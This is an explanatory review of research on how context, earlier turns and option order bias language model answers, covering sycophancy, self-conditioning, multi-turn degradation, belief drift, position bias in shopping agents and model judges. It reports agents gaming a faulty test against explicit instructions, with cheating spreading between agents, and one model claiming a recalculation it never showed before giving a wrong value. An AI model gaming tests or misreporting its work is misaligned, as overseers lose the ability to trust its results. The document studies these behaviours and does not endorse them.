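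Both changes have drawbacks. If documents can't attend to one another, the model can't use one to interpret another until it reaches the question. A report that refers only to "the company" stays ambiguous until then, even if the document beside it gives the name. If all the documents can attend to one another, the model computes about twice as many attention scores, a million instead of 500,500 for 1,000 tokens. Adding a document also changes the activations of all the others, so software can't reuse their saved keys and values. A model trained with a causal mask would probably need further training to handle either arrangement well.

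Most prompts also contain few passages whose order doesn't matter. The order of words within a document matters, as does the order of events in a story or of a request and its correction. Someone would have to mark the interchangeable passages before the model reads them. Salvatore and colleagues list a modified attention scheme by Ziqi Wang and colleagues (2024) among the existing remedies. They expect such changes to help mainly with tasks that draw on the whole text. The changes may do little for tasks that depend on the latest information.

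Order-invariant attention remains rare in general-purpose models, probably because developers can get much of its benefit while keeping causal attention. They can train on evidence in varied positions or repeat the request at the end of the prompt.

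## How earlier turns shape later answers

A chatbot's own replies become part of its context, so attention heads can match and copy them just as they do the user's messages. An answer chosen partly by chance can therefore make the same answer more likely later in the conversation.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to mark emails as urgent or routine, and in a fresh chat the model marks a certain borderline email urgent 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that its initial leaning is worth five examples, three urgent and two routine, and that every answer it gives counts as one more. After $u$ urgent and $r$ routine answers, the probability of "urgent" is

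$$\frac{3+u}{5+u+r}$$

If the model has already marked four similar emails urgent, the probability that it marks this one urgent is 7/9, or 78 per cent. If it marked those four routine, the probability is 3/9, or 33 per cent. The email and the weights are the same in both chats. Across many chats the average probability stays at 60 per cent, so a tester who looked only at the average would miss the effect.

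The model sampled the labels for the four emails from its own 60–40 split, so they contain no new information about what is urgent. If a person had marked the emails, the labels would be evidence of that person's standards.

### A first answer that sticks

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this with a single earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then asked for a final answer with the first one either left in the transcript or replaced with "xx". The second request also included advice from a fictitious second model, and this advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

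Across the kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials on average when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. With blank advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing "b" in the transcript was enough to stop the ordinary variation between runs, even though the letter gave no information about the city's latitude.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) found the same effect in newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models judged whether the narrator of a very short story had acted wrongly or acceptably. Huang and Zhang sampled 21 answers per story, then planted the less common answer in the transcript and asked again. A model that ignored the planted answer would have switched away from it 79 per cent of the time. The models switched about 42 per cent of the time when only the verdict was planted, and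 about 31 per cent when it came with a rationale of the model's usual length, so the less common answer became the more likely one.

### What happens when the user objects

Huang and Zhang mainly studied sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's view. In about 760,000 replays of eleven models, they added one line from the user after the committed answer and compared the result with an otherwise identical replay without that line. One line stated an opinion, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong." Another only disputed the answer: "I don't think your answer is right." The table shows how much each line raised the rate of changed answers, in percentage points:

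| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How easily an opinion moved a model barely predicted how easily a dispute would. The rank correlation between the two families of lines averaged −0.01 across ten models. Some models hardly moved at all. GPT-6 Astra, for example, changed its usual answer in 2 of 24,000 replays.

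The user's stated opinion moved models about 40 points more on stories where their own samples had been closely split than on stories where all 21 samples agreed. When a model had committed to an answer it rarely gave, adding the opinion made a return to its usual answer more likely. This happened in nine of ten models, with increases of 32.5 to 76.8 points, almost regardless of what the opinion was. A model that changes its answer after an objection may therefore be returning to its usual answer after an unusual first sample, and a count of changed answers alone can't distinguish this from deference to the user.

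Huang and Zhang asked models to track two counters through a series of arithmetic steps, a problem with a known answer. Under most forms of polite pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 70 to 91 per cent of its replies, up from 15 per cent without pressure, and usually reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated an opinion. In one transcript, it correctly answered that a counter was below 93.5. When the user disagreed, it announced a careful recalculation but showed no calculations, and gave the value as 94 when it was actually 87.

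Nine of the eleven models ran with reasoning off or set to the minimum, so these rates may not hold when the same models reason at length.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's mistakes can also become examples for it to follow. Sinha, Arun and colleagues call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

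If a model's chance of getting a turn right is always $p$, half of its runs will still be free of errors after

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

turns. For $p = 0.99$, that is about 69 turns. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were free of errors by turn 15. Its accuracy per turn was falling as the chat went on.

The longer context alone could have caused the fall in accuracy. To separate its effect from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new turn wrong. With an entirely correct history, models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3,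 were still almost perfect at turn 100. But even these models became less accurate as the share of errors in the history increased.

Sinha and colleagues connect this to in-context learning. A transcript full of wrong sums resembles a set of demonstrations, so the most likely continuation is another wrong sum.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may make it less likely to continue whatever pattern it sees. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn afresh. Its written reasoning didn't refer back to its old answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or check their answers did not remove the effect,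 but deleting earlier turns from the context reduced it.

Other text in a long chat can also cause errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserted blocks of text disrupted a counter that the model wrote down and read back at every step, but affected the work within each step far less. A decline over a long session therefore doesn't show self-conditioning without a comparison between correct and incorrect histories of the same length.

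### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often explain what they want over several messages, and a model that answers after the first has to guess the rest. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models' answers get in such conversations. They split 600 complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The user first asked only how long it would be until Jay was ready, and supplied the numbers later.

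One study tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated chats. Models scored on average 39 per cent lower when they received a request in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1 per cent of the original score, so the rewording involved in splitting the request explains little of the loss.

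Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times and compared a model's 90th-percentile score with its 10th-percentile score. The gap between them more than doubled when the request arrived in pieces, while the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16 per cent. Users could still get a good run, but it depended much more on chance. A gap of about 30 points remained even when the model always picked the most probable token. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the chat.

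In programming and mathematics, chats scored 30.9 on average when the model first proposed a full solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, because some problems may both lead to early answers and be harder. A more direct comparison comes from four tasks on which GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user gave it the pieces of the problem one at a time, 76.6 when the user then repeated them all in a final message, and 90.9 when it got the same list in a fresh chat. In the last two cases, the latest message contained all the information, so the earlier conversation probably lowered the score by about 14 points.

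OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, lost about as much as the other models. Fresh reasoning can bypass old mistakes in the running-total task, where each turn states everything needed for the next step. But in Laban and colleagues' chats, the model often had to answer before it knew the full request. The reasoning models also wrote 33 per cent longer replies, and Laban and colleagues think longer replies introduced more assumptions, which the models then confused with what the user had asked for.

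Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how a model's own replies affect its later answers, using newer models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed 2,973 chats of this kind, keeping the user's messages but replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of chats, it rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, so shortening the context doesn't explain the improvement.

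An average this small can come from large effects that mostly cancel out, because earlier replies contain both useful work and bad guesses. Li and colleagues then took 237 chats in which the model had done clearly worse than it did with a complete request, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7 per cent of the chats, at least one replacement improved the final answer. They had picked chats that went badly and tried about six replacements in each, so some of the improvements may have been luck.

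Other papers have found the same drop. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found it in questions that require combining several facts, and giving the model a search tool did not remove it. *Found in Conversation* (2026) measured drops of at least 31 per cent in models such as Phi-4-14B, but further training recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the loss. Like models' poor use of information in the middle of long prompts, the problem depends partly on what developers train for.

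### Opinions that shift with the context

Context can influence a model's answer more when the question has no correct answer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. They use "belief" to mean the position a model states, without assuming anything about what underlies it.

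After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 per cent. GPT-5's rate rose to 72.7 per cent when the other model used a specific persuasion technique, such as supplying facts. These shifts aren't necessarily a bias, since a good argument is a reason to change one's mind.

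Text that a model reads can also shift its later answers, which is closer to accidental influence than to deliberate persuasion. Geng and colleagues gave models up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, then asked them 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2 per cent of the questions, and the other five models changed theirs on 6.7 to 18.4 per cent. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but stated positions generally moved towards the politics of the text, which such variation would not explain. The shifts were smaller when the models did their own web research, perhaps because they kept only short excerpts and notes.

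The shift didn't depend on a few relevant passages. When Geng and colleagues masked the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, Grok 4 still changed its position in 83 to 90 per cent of cases for one group of conservative texts. They think the overall framing of the text matters more than its specific claims. This explanation is tentative, because their measure of closeness could have missed sentences that were less obviously relevant.

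The models also had to choose between software tools or options that implied a position. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's choices changed in 40.0 per cent of cases, more often than its stated positions did. In a persuasion test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated positions mostly shifted in the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

### When one agent sees another cheat

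Models increasingly work as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks and often share files with other agents, so one agent's output becomes part of another's context. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when that output is a cheat.

Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When working alone, 7 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which marked a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

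The agents may have imitated what was in front of them, much as a model continues a pattern of labels. They may instead have inferred from the word "accepted" that the rule didn't really apply. Vaid considers both explanations, and later experiments separated the example from the approval. Combining three of them gives a rough comparison for the same model:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
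|---|---|
| No cheat and no statement about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Only a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, without labels or that sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted, with that sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The second row is the best evidence that agents inferred what was allowed, because those agents had no cheat to imitate. Approval also changed the effect of an identical example. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 per cent of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the record showed it as accepted. The inference was poor, because the sentence explained only how the labels worked and the instructions still prohibited the cheat.

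Permission doesn't fully explain why cheating spreads between agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

These results fit imitation, but an example of cheating also shows an agent how to pass a test that its own correct code has just failed. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so literal copying of tokens does not explain the cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Neither imitation nor learning a method explains this result well, because these agents had seen no cheating or approval, only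 signs that honest work would not pass.

Agents also followed examples that appeared to be their own. When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it presented the same code as a teammate's.

A model doesn't always copy a cheat that appears in its context. In 84 cases where the context included an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. That may not hold in every setting, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

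### What a new chat removes and what notes keep

These effects end in a new chat that contains none of the old text, so the model would again mark the borderline email urgent 60 per cent of the time. When a chat goes wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new chat with the result. Their tests support this, since models did nearly as well with a list of the pieces of a request as with the original request.

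Vaid measured how much an accepted cheat in one agent's record affects a new agent that takes over from it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a second problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

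However, an effect can still carry over to a new chat through notes. If a summary or saved memory of the email chat includes the line "the user wants borderline emails marked urgent", four partly random answers become an instruction. Nothing in the next chat shows that the first answer could easily have gone the other way, and the model may follow the instruction more consistently than it would have followed the four answers.

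The wording of the request for a summary therefore matters. Laban and colleagues ask only for what the user said, which should leave out the model's own guesses, while a summary of the whole conversation may include them. Someone who suspects that a summary contains such guesses can ask the same question in new chats, several times with the summary and several times with only the user's original facts.

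## Choices that follow the order of the options

Even in a new chat, the order of the options in a prompt can change which one a model picks. A random order carries no information about which option is best, so to measure this effect, researchers shuffle the list many times and count how often the model picks the option in each position.

### A shopping agent and eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had three models buy from it: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed each model a screenshot of eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste, staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. In the prompt, they said the shopper had no particular requirements and told the model to pick what would suit a typical person and explain its reasoning before buying.

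The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product. On every page they shuffled the products, randomly varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and added tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because the products were in random order, any systematic link between position and choice was an effect of position.

To measure that effect, they fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying choices. In slightly shortened form, it is

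$$U_{ij} = \beta_{\text{row}} + \beta_{\text{column}} + \gamma^{\top} z_{ij} + \theta_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{U_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_{ik}}}$$

$U_{ij}$ is the score of product $j$ on page $i$. The first two terms depend only on the product's position. The vector $z_{ij}$ holds its tags, price, rating and number of reviews, $\gamma$ holds their weights, and $\theta_j$ is the product's own appeal. The second formula is again the softmax, which turns the eight scores into probabilities.

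The table gives the position coefficients, with the bottom row and the fourth column set to zero for comparison. Its last two rows are calculated from the coefficients, assuming all eight products are identical. In that case, a model without position bias would choose each position 12.5 per cent of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
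| First column | −0.30 | 1.12 | −0.26 |
| Second column | 0.56 | 0.02 | −0.74 |
| Third column | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Most chosen place | top row, second column (27%) | top row, first column (37%) | top row, third column (20%) |
| Least chosen place | bottom row, first column (3%) | bottom row, third column (4%) | bottom row, second column (6%) |

For Claude Sonnet 4, a product in the bottom right corner has a position score of zero, and $e^0$ is 1. A product in the second column of the top row has a score of 1.22 + 0.56 = 1.78, and $e^{1.78}$ is about 5.9. These exponentials add up to 22.0 across the eight positions, so the two shares are 4.5 and 27 per cent. The third column of the top row gets 23 per cent. Moving a product from the bottom right to the middle of the top row therefore raises its share at least fivefold, while moving it to the top left raises it only to 11 per cent. These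 are estimates for identical products. On a real page, a rival product's better rating or lower price can offset a better position.

All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns, so a seller couldn't find one position that was best for all three.

### Instructions, text-only lists and a model update

In a second round, Allouah and colleagues told the models not to be influenced by a product's position. The top-row coefficient fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude, from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Gemini. Gemini's column preferences also weakened. Being in the top row still multiplied the odds that Claude would choose a product by 2.8, down from 3.5.

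Telling the models in one more sentence that the user was price sensitive had a larger effect. The top-row coefficient dropped to about 0.6 for Claude and GPT-4.1 and to −0.21 for Gemini, and the models became much more sensitive to price. Position seems to matter most when the request gives the model little other basis for choosing.

The effect also appeared when the researchers supplied the products as a plain list of data, as shopping software might use, instead of a picture. They estimated that Claude would choose a product about 4 per cent of the time when it was listed last and about seven times as often when it was listed first. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first position, with smaller peaks at the third and fifth, and Gemini favoured the third. The instruction to ignore position weakened these preferences but didn't remove them.

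While the study was under way, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview slightly favoured the bottom row, with a top-row position lowering a product's odds of being chosen by about 7 per cent (coefficient −0.07). In the official version, a top-row position raised those odds by 80 per cent (coefficient 0.59). The best-selling desk lamp and toilet paper also changed, although the products were the same. Between early August and late September 2025, the official version's preference for the top row grew further, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

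### What a better place is worth

The same coefficients show how much more a seller could charge for a product in a better place. For Claude, the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and the price coefficient is −1.623 per unit of the logarithm of price. The two effects cancel when the price rises by a factor of

$$\lambda = e^{1.224/1.623} \approx 2.13$$

A product could cost more than twice as much in the top row as in the bottom row and still sell as well. The equivalent price increase is 91 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 17 per cent for Gemini.

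A test from October 2026 found much lower values for some models. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed a model two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same rating and specifications and asked it to recommend one by answering "Left" or "Right". When the products differed only in order, every model almost always picked the first. The researchers then raised the first product's price until the model switched. An increase of at most 3.2 per cent was enough for the models that were highly sensitive to price. GPT-4o mini switched at 14 per cent, while Amazon's Nova Micro and the small Llama 3.1 8B still hadn't switched at 80 per cent.

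Differences in setup explain some of the apparent conflict between the two studies. In the two-product test, the options differed only in price, so a careful model had an obvious reason to choose the cheaper one. In the mock shop, eight products differed in several ways at once, and doubling a product's price only cut its odds of being chosen to about a third of what they had been. The price difference needed to offset a product's position depends on how strongly the model reacts to price in that setting.

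When the products also differed by a sales claim, such as "Recommended by audio experts", GPT-4o chose the first one in 56.3 per cent of trials overall. The share rose to about 65 per cent with claims that had little effect. Buecheler and colleagues mostly tested older models, but they also tested Jev, a newer model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev chose the first product 60.1 per cent of the time.

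Llama 3.1 8B chose by position in about 97 per cent of trials. If an experimenter puts each product first equally often, a model that chooses this way picks each product about half the time, just as it would if it had compared them and found them equally good. Counterbalancing, which means presenting the options in both orders and averaging the results, removes the advantage of position from the average. The experimenter still has to look at the two orders separately to learn whether the model compared the products at all.

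### Lists of up to 160 candidates

Many tasks involve far more than eight options, such as choosing a diagnosis code or the right document for a question. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models numbered lists of candidates, only one of them correct. On 1,000 questions that required finding the right passage, as the list grew from 5 to 160 candidates, accuracy fell from 99.3 to 91.2 per cent for Qwen3-30B, from 95.3 to 62.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 88.0 to 28.7 per cent for Phi-4-mini.

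The models also picked more and more often from the beginning of the list. In a medical diagnosis task with 160 candidates, the correct answer was equally likely to be at any position, so about 20 per cent of choices should have come from the first fifth of the list. The actual share was 46 per cent for Qwen3-30B, 69 per cent for Phi-4-mini and 81 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

A longer list also makes the prompt longer, and models often have trouble with long prompts. To test the effect of length alone, Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without adding candidates. Accuracy changed by at most 8.5 percentage points and sometimes rose, so prompt length explains only a small part of the loss in accuracy.

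In another experiment, models tended to stick with an early candidate. The researchers first gave a model a list without the correct candidate and noted which wrong one it rated highest. They then inserted the correct candidate at different points in the list. The later it appeared, the less often it replaced the wrong one as the model's top choice. Stronger models sometimes did slightly better again when the correct candidate was near the very end.

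Asking the model to reason step by step raised accuracy but did little to reduce the preference for early candidates. Combining the answers from several shuffled lists helped more, as did splitting the candidates into small groups and then having the model choose among the winners. Each method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 160 candidates by roughly 20 points but required running the model more often.

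OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 did better with long lists, but its accuracy on the diagnosis task fell from 98.5 per cent with 5 candidates to 77.5 per cent with 160 and 49.0 per cent with 640. Lin and colleagues measured only its accuracy, so their results don't show whether it favoured early candidates.

### A place in the list or a liking for "A"

A model that often answers "1" when choosing from a numbered list may favour the first position, or it may tend to produce the token "1". Lin and colleagues separated these explanations by numbering long lists backwards, so that early candidates had the high numbers. The models still preferred the early candidates, so position mattered more in these lists than any bias towards low numbers.

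Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an earlier experiment on ordinary multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* reports their tests of 20 models on questions with options marked A to D or A to E. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, moving every correct answer to A raised the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-30B from 53.1 to 68.2 per cent, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2 per cent. On a sample where each letter was correct equally often, the model chose A 34.6 per cent of the time and D 15.8 per cent.

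To find out whether the letter or the position was responsible, the researchers first shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be marked B and the third A. Any preference for a position would then be spread across all the letters, leaving only a preference for the letters themselves. They also tried removing the letters and having the model give the text of its answer, which left only the effect of position. They measured the bias as the standard deviation in accuracy when the correct answer's position or letter changed. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points in the usual format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of its bias came from the letters.

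The result doesn't hold equally for every model. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced position bias after the letters were removed. In Llama 2 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance on two of the three tests, which suggests that its preferences for certain letters and certain positions had partly cancelled each other out. Removing the letters also changed the task. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of whole answers, and accuracy usually fell.

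The two studies can both be right. The letters A to D appear in many quizzes and exams, so a model could learn to expect some of them more than others. It is much less likely to have learned a preference between 137 and 138. Order can also have a much larger effect in a list of 160 candidates. But the studies used different models and tasks, three years apart, so this explanation is still a guess.

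Other work has found biases towards different options. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 43 models favoured "A" even when the order of the options was random, and another that found a preference for the last option. Its review concludes that researchers agree the bias is large but still dispute its direction.

Many experiments don't separate the two effects. The agents in the two-product test had to answer "Left" or "Right", so a bias toward the word "Left" could have made them choose the first product more often. In Allouah and colleagues' text-only test, the models answered with a product number, so a bias toward "1" could have affected the results. Which effect caused a bad choice makes little difference to a shop or a user, but it matters for a remedy, because changing the labels can help only if the labels are the cause.

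### Models that judge pairs of answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge, showing it two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They then use the verdicts to rank or train models. The standard check for position bias is to swap the answers and ask again.

Suppose a judge picks answer X with a probability of 80 per cent when X comes first and 60 per cent when it comes second. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If first place multiplies an answer's odds by a fixed factor and second place divides them by the same factor, the odds without any position effect are

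$$\sqrt{4 \times 1.5} \approx 2.45$$

or 71 per cent, and the factor is $\sqrt{4/1.5}$, about 1.63. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that, under this assumption, both orders together identify the preference and the position effect. A single order can't, because odds of 4 to 1 could come from a much better answer, a strong liking for first place, or any mixture of the two.

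Early judges often failed the swap test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which swapping the answers changed 25 to 50 per cent of verdicts. In Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small experiment with 29 pairs of answers, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 72 per cent of pairs. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 59 per cent, which could be chance. The answers were close in quality, and when the judges rated them separately, the average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10. Over 50 runs of each comparison, with the answers in random order, about one verdict in seven went against the majority.

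A judge can also change its mind when it receives exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by sending the original prompt twice and subtracting:

$$E = (\text{share of verdicts changed by the swap}) - (\text{share changed by a repeat})$$

A model judging two answers may change its verdict when their order is swapped, but it may also do so when the same prompt is repeated. The effect of order can therefore be measured by subtracting the rate of changes after a repeat from the rate after a swap. If a swap changes 12 verdicts in 100 and a repeat changes 4, the excess is 8. A test in October 2026 used 439 pairs of answers. For five judges released that year, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the excess was at most 6 in 100. For two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o,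 it was 37 and 21.

The same study tested eight typed decision models, which, like Jev, return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. All eight had a position bias, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. The excess was 8 for Jev and 24 for the worst model. These models cost far less to run than ordinary judges, and six of the eight almost never changed a verdict when asked again, so the bias is easy to overlook.

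### Why some recent judges still have the bias

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found much more mixed results. They measured how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from one half. A judge that picks the same position in both orders for 10 per cent of pairs, and the same answer in both orders for the rest, picks that position 55 per cent of the time and scores 0.05. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 and the small Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. Without ties, Qwen's score means that swapping the answers changed its verdict in at least 38 per cent of pairs. Yet it was one of the most consistent judges when the same prompt was repeated, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

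The strong effects come from particular models, and none of Lukassen and colleagues' five newest judges was in this group of 21, so the two studies don't contradict each other about any recent model. Both tested GPT-4o, which looks worse in Lukassen and colleagues' test (an excess of at least 21 in 100) than in Norman and colleagues' (a score of 0.045). The studies used different answers and prompts, and they also measured different things. A judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others changes many verdicts when the answers are swapped, but its score for an overall lean stays close to zero.

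The effect of order also depends on the task. On a harder set of questions about mathematics, programming and other subjects, swapping the answers changed 17 per cent of verdicts for the median judge, compared with 9 per cent on ordinary chat questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 8 to 25 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on the harder set. Difficulty probably tends to increase the effect because order matters most when a judge is unsure. Across most of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, the decision models changed 30 per cent of the verdicts to which they had given a probability below 0.6, and 3 per cent of those above 0.9.

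The reasoning settings also differed. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 0.083 and 0.094. Lukassen and colleagues had their text-writing judges explain each comparison before giving a verdict. That may have helped, but writing out reasons isn't enough by itself to prevent position bias. The shopping agents explained their choices and still followed position, and step-by-step reasoning did little to reduce the bias in GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. Running the same recent judge on the same pairs with reasoning on and off would test the effect directly.

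Developers can counterbalance the order without settling this first. Counterbalancing doubled the cost for the decision models and changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. It's also a better use of money than repeating one order. In an experiment by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, which Didenko and colleagues summarise, GPT-4's agreement with human verdicts was 62.5 per cent when the budget covered both orders and 60.9 per cent when the same budget went on repeats alone.

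### What the architecture leaves to training

The preference for early candidates in long lists fits the rollout theory, which predicts that tokens near the beginning or end of a prompt influence the output most. But greater influence doesn't by itself make a candidate more likely to be chosen. If the first product has terrible reviews, a model that draws heavily on its description should be less likely to buy it. Something in addition to the causal mask must explain why the extra influence favors early candidates.

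Lin and colleagues found that, with 80 candidates, Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini gave more of it to later candidates, yet both models mostly chose early ones. Attention weights are therefore a poor predictor of the choice, but this doesn't refute the rollout theory, which combines attention across layers with the residual stream.

The shopping results are harder to explain by architecture. GPT-4.1's preference for the top left corner looks like simple primacy. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first place in a text list but avoided the first column of a grid, using the same weights for both. Gemini's preference was weakest for the second column and strongest for the third, which a general pull towards the beginning or the end would not produce. The three companies have not published their architectures in detail, so architectural differences could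 explain some of the differences between models. They can't explain why Gemini's preference for the top row reversed when the prompt mentioned a price-sensitive user, because its architecture and weights stayed the same.

The reversal after Gemini's update points towards training as the cause, but not conclusively, because Allouah and colleagues could observe only the model's choices, and Google might also have changed the design or the surrounding software. Zheng and colleagues compared models within the same families. LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights learned from the same data and share a basic design, yet their preferences for letters followed no consistent pattern. The researchers suspect that the preferences result from an interaction between the training data, its order, the model's size and other settings, but they did not test this.

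Training can explain these choices only if it teaches a model to infer something about an option from its position or label. Online shops and search engines usually put popular or relevant items near the top, so a model trained on web pages could learn to guess the top option. That guess becomes a bias when the order is random. Comparison data can contain a cruder pattern. In the collection of judging tests that Lukassen and colleagues used, the better answer always came first until they shuffled the order, and Norman and colleagues had to do the same with another collection. A model trained on comparisons arranged like that could get every comparison right by always choosing the first answer.

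An experiment could test this by training several copies of one model from the same starting weights and on the same comparisons, changing only the position of the better option. It would come first for some copies, last for others and in a random position for the rest. If each copy's later choices followed its own training order, training would determine the direction of the bias. A bias that all the copies shared, even those trained on random orders, would have to come from the architecture or the starting weights, and repeating the experiment from new random weights could separate those two causes. Wu and colleagues came close to this experiment when they trained small networks, which favoured early items even when the match was equally likely to be anywhere. But the task was to find a matching item, not to choose between options that all fit the request.

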